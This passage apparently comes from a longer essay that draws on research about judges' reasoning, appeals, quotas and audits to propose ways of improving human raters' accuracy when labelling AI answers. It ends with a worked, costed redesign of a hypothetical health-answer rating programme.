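Judges often explain their decisions, and writing the reasons before deciding can reduce bias. In *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, Zhuang Liu (2018) gave serving Chinese judges a case and tried to make some of them dislike the defendant. Those who had to write down their reasons before deciding were significantly less affected by the dislike than those who decided straight away. Making judges spend time thinking before they decided had a similar effect. In a third study, having someone else write the reasons, as many judges have their clerks do, strengthened the judges' bias.

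So part of the benefit may come from slowing down. If so, a form that makes raters wait would do some of the same good without anyone having to write or read explanations. But the experiments tested whether judges could resist a feeling about the defendant. The main worry with raters is hurried reading, and the experiments don't show whether having to give reasons makes a hurried person read more carefully.

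The reasons judges give can also hide a bias. *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019) found that judges influenced by irrelevant facts could use a range of legal techniques to justify their decisions.

AI makes it easy to get the order wrong by deciding before writing out the reasons. *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) describes a court in Shenzhen where the judge decides first, a language model writes the reasoning, and the judge then revises it. This resembles the arrangement that strengthened bias in the 2018 experiment, although nobody has shown that it does so in Shenzhen. A rating form would have the same weakness if it let raters choose an answer and then drafted the explanation for them.

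Having to give written reasons may also change which considerations influence a decision. *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) studied cases where the formal rule and the fair result diverge. According to a summary from Bar-Ilan University, judges who had to justify their decisions in writing followed the formal rule more closely. Raters who have to give written reasons might likewise follow their guidelines more closely. That is useful when they are checking facts, but could be a drawback when the developer wants their honest reaction to a joke or a condolence message.

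### Who would appeal a rating?

Random audits mostly check decisions that were right. In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995), the economist Steven Shavell argued that appeals can target errors better because the losing party often knows whether the decision was wrong. If appealing is worthwhile only for people with a good case, the higher court will mostly review wrong decisions.

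Let *S* be what the loser would gain from a reversal, and let *k* be the full cost of appealing, including any fee. Let π be the chance of winning the appeal, which is higher if the decision was wrong. Only people with wrong decisions appeal when

$$\pi_{\text{right}}\,S<k<\pi_{\text{wrong}}\,S$$

Suppose $10,000 is at stake, and an appeal would succeed 70% of the time against a wrong decision and 10% of the time against a right one. If appealing costs between $1,000 and $7,000, it is worthwhile on average only for people who received a wrong decision. The state can adjust the cost with fees or subsidies. If 100 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, a random audit of 100 decisions would include only about ten of the wrong ones. If everyone with a wrong decision appealed, the higher court would see all 100 and correct about 70.

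Real appeals fall short of this. Some people can't afford them, and others, like the Brazilian litigants who appealed to gain time, benefit even if they lose. An appeal also needs a losing party to bring it. An applicant can appeal when the patent office refuses a patent, but when the office wrongly grants one, the losers are competitors and customers, who took no part in the examination. Generic drug makers do sue later, and Frakes and Wasserman estimate that these lawsuits would undo about two-thirds of the delay that extra examination would prevent. But the litigation costs roughly $235,000 per patent in legal and administrative expenses.

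When a rater approves a bad AI answer, no one harmed by the decision is there to appeal it either. The people it may harm are future users, who won't know that anyone rated it. A user who followed the advice and found it false would be well placed to appeal, but many answers that raters see never reach a user. Raters can contest a reviewer's correction if the vendor lets them, and they know what they checked. These appeals mainly protect raters from unfair marks, since a rater who missed an error has no reason to appeal.

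The developer could use an AI model as the appellant, having it argue against the rater's verdicts. Since the model pays no fee, it might challenge every verdict. Limiting the number of challenges would serve the same purpose as Shavell's fee, particularly if successful challenges didn't count against the limit. The model also needs information that the rater missed, and if it shares the rater's bias toward confident prose, it will challenge the wrong verdicts.

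### Repairing a quota

After studying Croatia's courts, Chen and Nagarathinam suggest four changes for agencies that want to keep their quotas but make them less harmful. They don't test any of the changes, and Croatia already had versions of two.

Complexity weights, which Croatia uses, give judges more credit for harder cases. This removes the most obvious reason to avoid a long trial. But an easy trial earns the same credit as a difficult one in the same category, and the weights don't help if the total required is too high. In 2020 Croatia's justice ministry raised targets by as much as 50% in some divisions. About half the judges at the High Commercial Court couldn't meet theirs.

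Croatia also penalized reversals, yet the month-end surge appeared every year. The surge might have been worse without the penalty. A rating platform could make such a penalty more effective by checking verdicts within days instead of waiting years for enough appeals.

Rolling windows look more promising. A Croatian municipal judge must close about 14 standard cases a month. Rushing two cases on the last day raises that month's count by about 15%, but would raise a count covering the past three months by only 5%. The window has to roll because a quarterly total with a fixed end date could produce four larger surges a year, much as US judges rush before the two dates of the six-month list.

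The remaining proposal is to re-review decisions made close to a deadline. GAO's *Board of Veterans’ Appeals Has Made Improvements in Quality Assurance* (2005) reports that, after earlier criticism, the Board closed a gap in its quality reviews by making sure the sample included decisions from the end of the fiscal year. If reviewers checked only decisions from the last two days, the rush would probably move to the day before. It is safer to check some decisions from every day and a larger share of the late ones, then give each late decision less weight when estimating the overall error rate.

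### A redesign of one rating programme

The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (2022) warns that no single system suits every agency. It lists what each agency has to decide, including who reviews, how they select cases, what standard they use and at what stage they step in. The following example covers these decisions for an imaginary programme in which raters mark 1,000 answers to health questions each week as acceptable or not. All its numbers are assumptions.

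Raters currently get six minutes per answer at $20 an hour, and they have to give a reason only when they reject an answer. Of the 1,000 answers, 100 contain a serious error. Raters examine 40% of the answers carefully and find 80% of the errors in them. They skim the rest and find 20% of the errors there. In total, they catch 44 errors and miss 56.

The developer starts by allowing raters 15 minutes for each of the 300 answers that mention a dose, a drug interaction or a diagnosis, and five minutes for each of the other 700. Raters are paid for the time they take, up to twice the allowance, and the vendor looks at their speed only as an average over the past four weeks.

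The form's buttons for accepting and rejecting an answer stay disabled until the rater names the answer's riskiest claim, the source they checked and what they found there. The rater records formatting faults in a separate box, where they can't count as a reason for rejection. The form has no option to generate text for the rater.

Each week a separate firm rechecks 100 answers. The developer picks them at random, but samples at a higher rate from answers rated on the last day of a delivery period. The firm earns a fixed fee and sees the rater's verdict only after giving its own.

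An answer becomes contested if the auditor and the rater disagree, if a rater objects to a correction, or if an AI model challenges the verdict. The model can make 50 challenges a week, and each must point to a specific claim and source. A specialist then reads both arguments without knowing who made them. If the dispute is about a fact, the specialist's finding replaces the verdict before the data go into training. If it is about tone or clarity, both opinions stay in the data and nobody loses pay. The raters never meet to agree on a score.

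Suppose raters now examine 70% of answers carefully. They catch 62 errors on their own, the audit finds three more, and the model's challenges reveal another ten. The auditors and specialists earn $40 an hour and spend 15 minutes on each item. For simplicity, the table counts only the model's 50 challenges as contested items.

| Part of the redesign | Extra weekly cost | Extra errors caught | Cost per extra error |
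|---|---|---|---|
| Longer allowances and reasons | $667 | 18 | $37 |
| Audit of 100 answers | $1,000 | 3 | $333 |
| 50 contested items | $500 | 10 | $50 |
| Total | $2,167 | 31 | $70 |

The programme's cost roughly doubles, from $2,000 to $4,167 a week. The audit is the only part that can show whether raters became more careful, although it looks like poor value. If they didn't, the extra money would catch only about 14 more errors, at around $150 each.

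The developer should therefore try the safeguard on a random half of the raters first and compare them with the rest. So few ordinary answers are bad that the developer would have to recheck about 2,200 from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement in the example. About 120 planted errors per group would be enough, if the verdicts can be treated as independent. The planted errors have to be as hard to find as the real ones, or the developer may learn only that raters have become good at finding planted errors.
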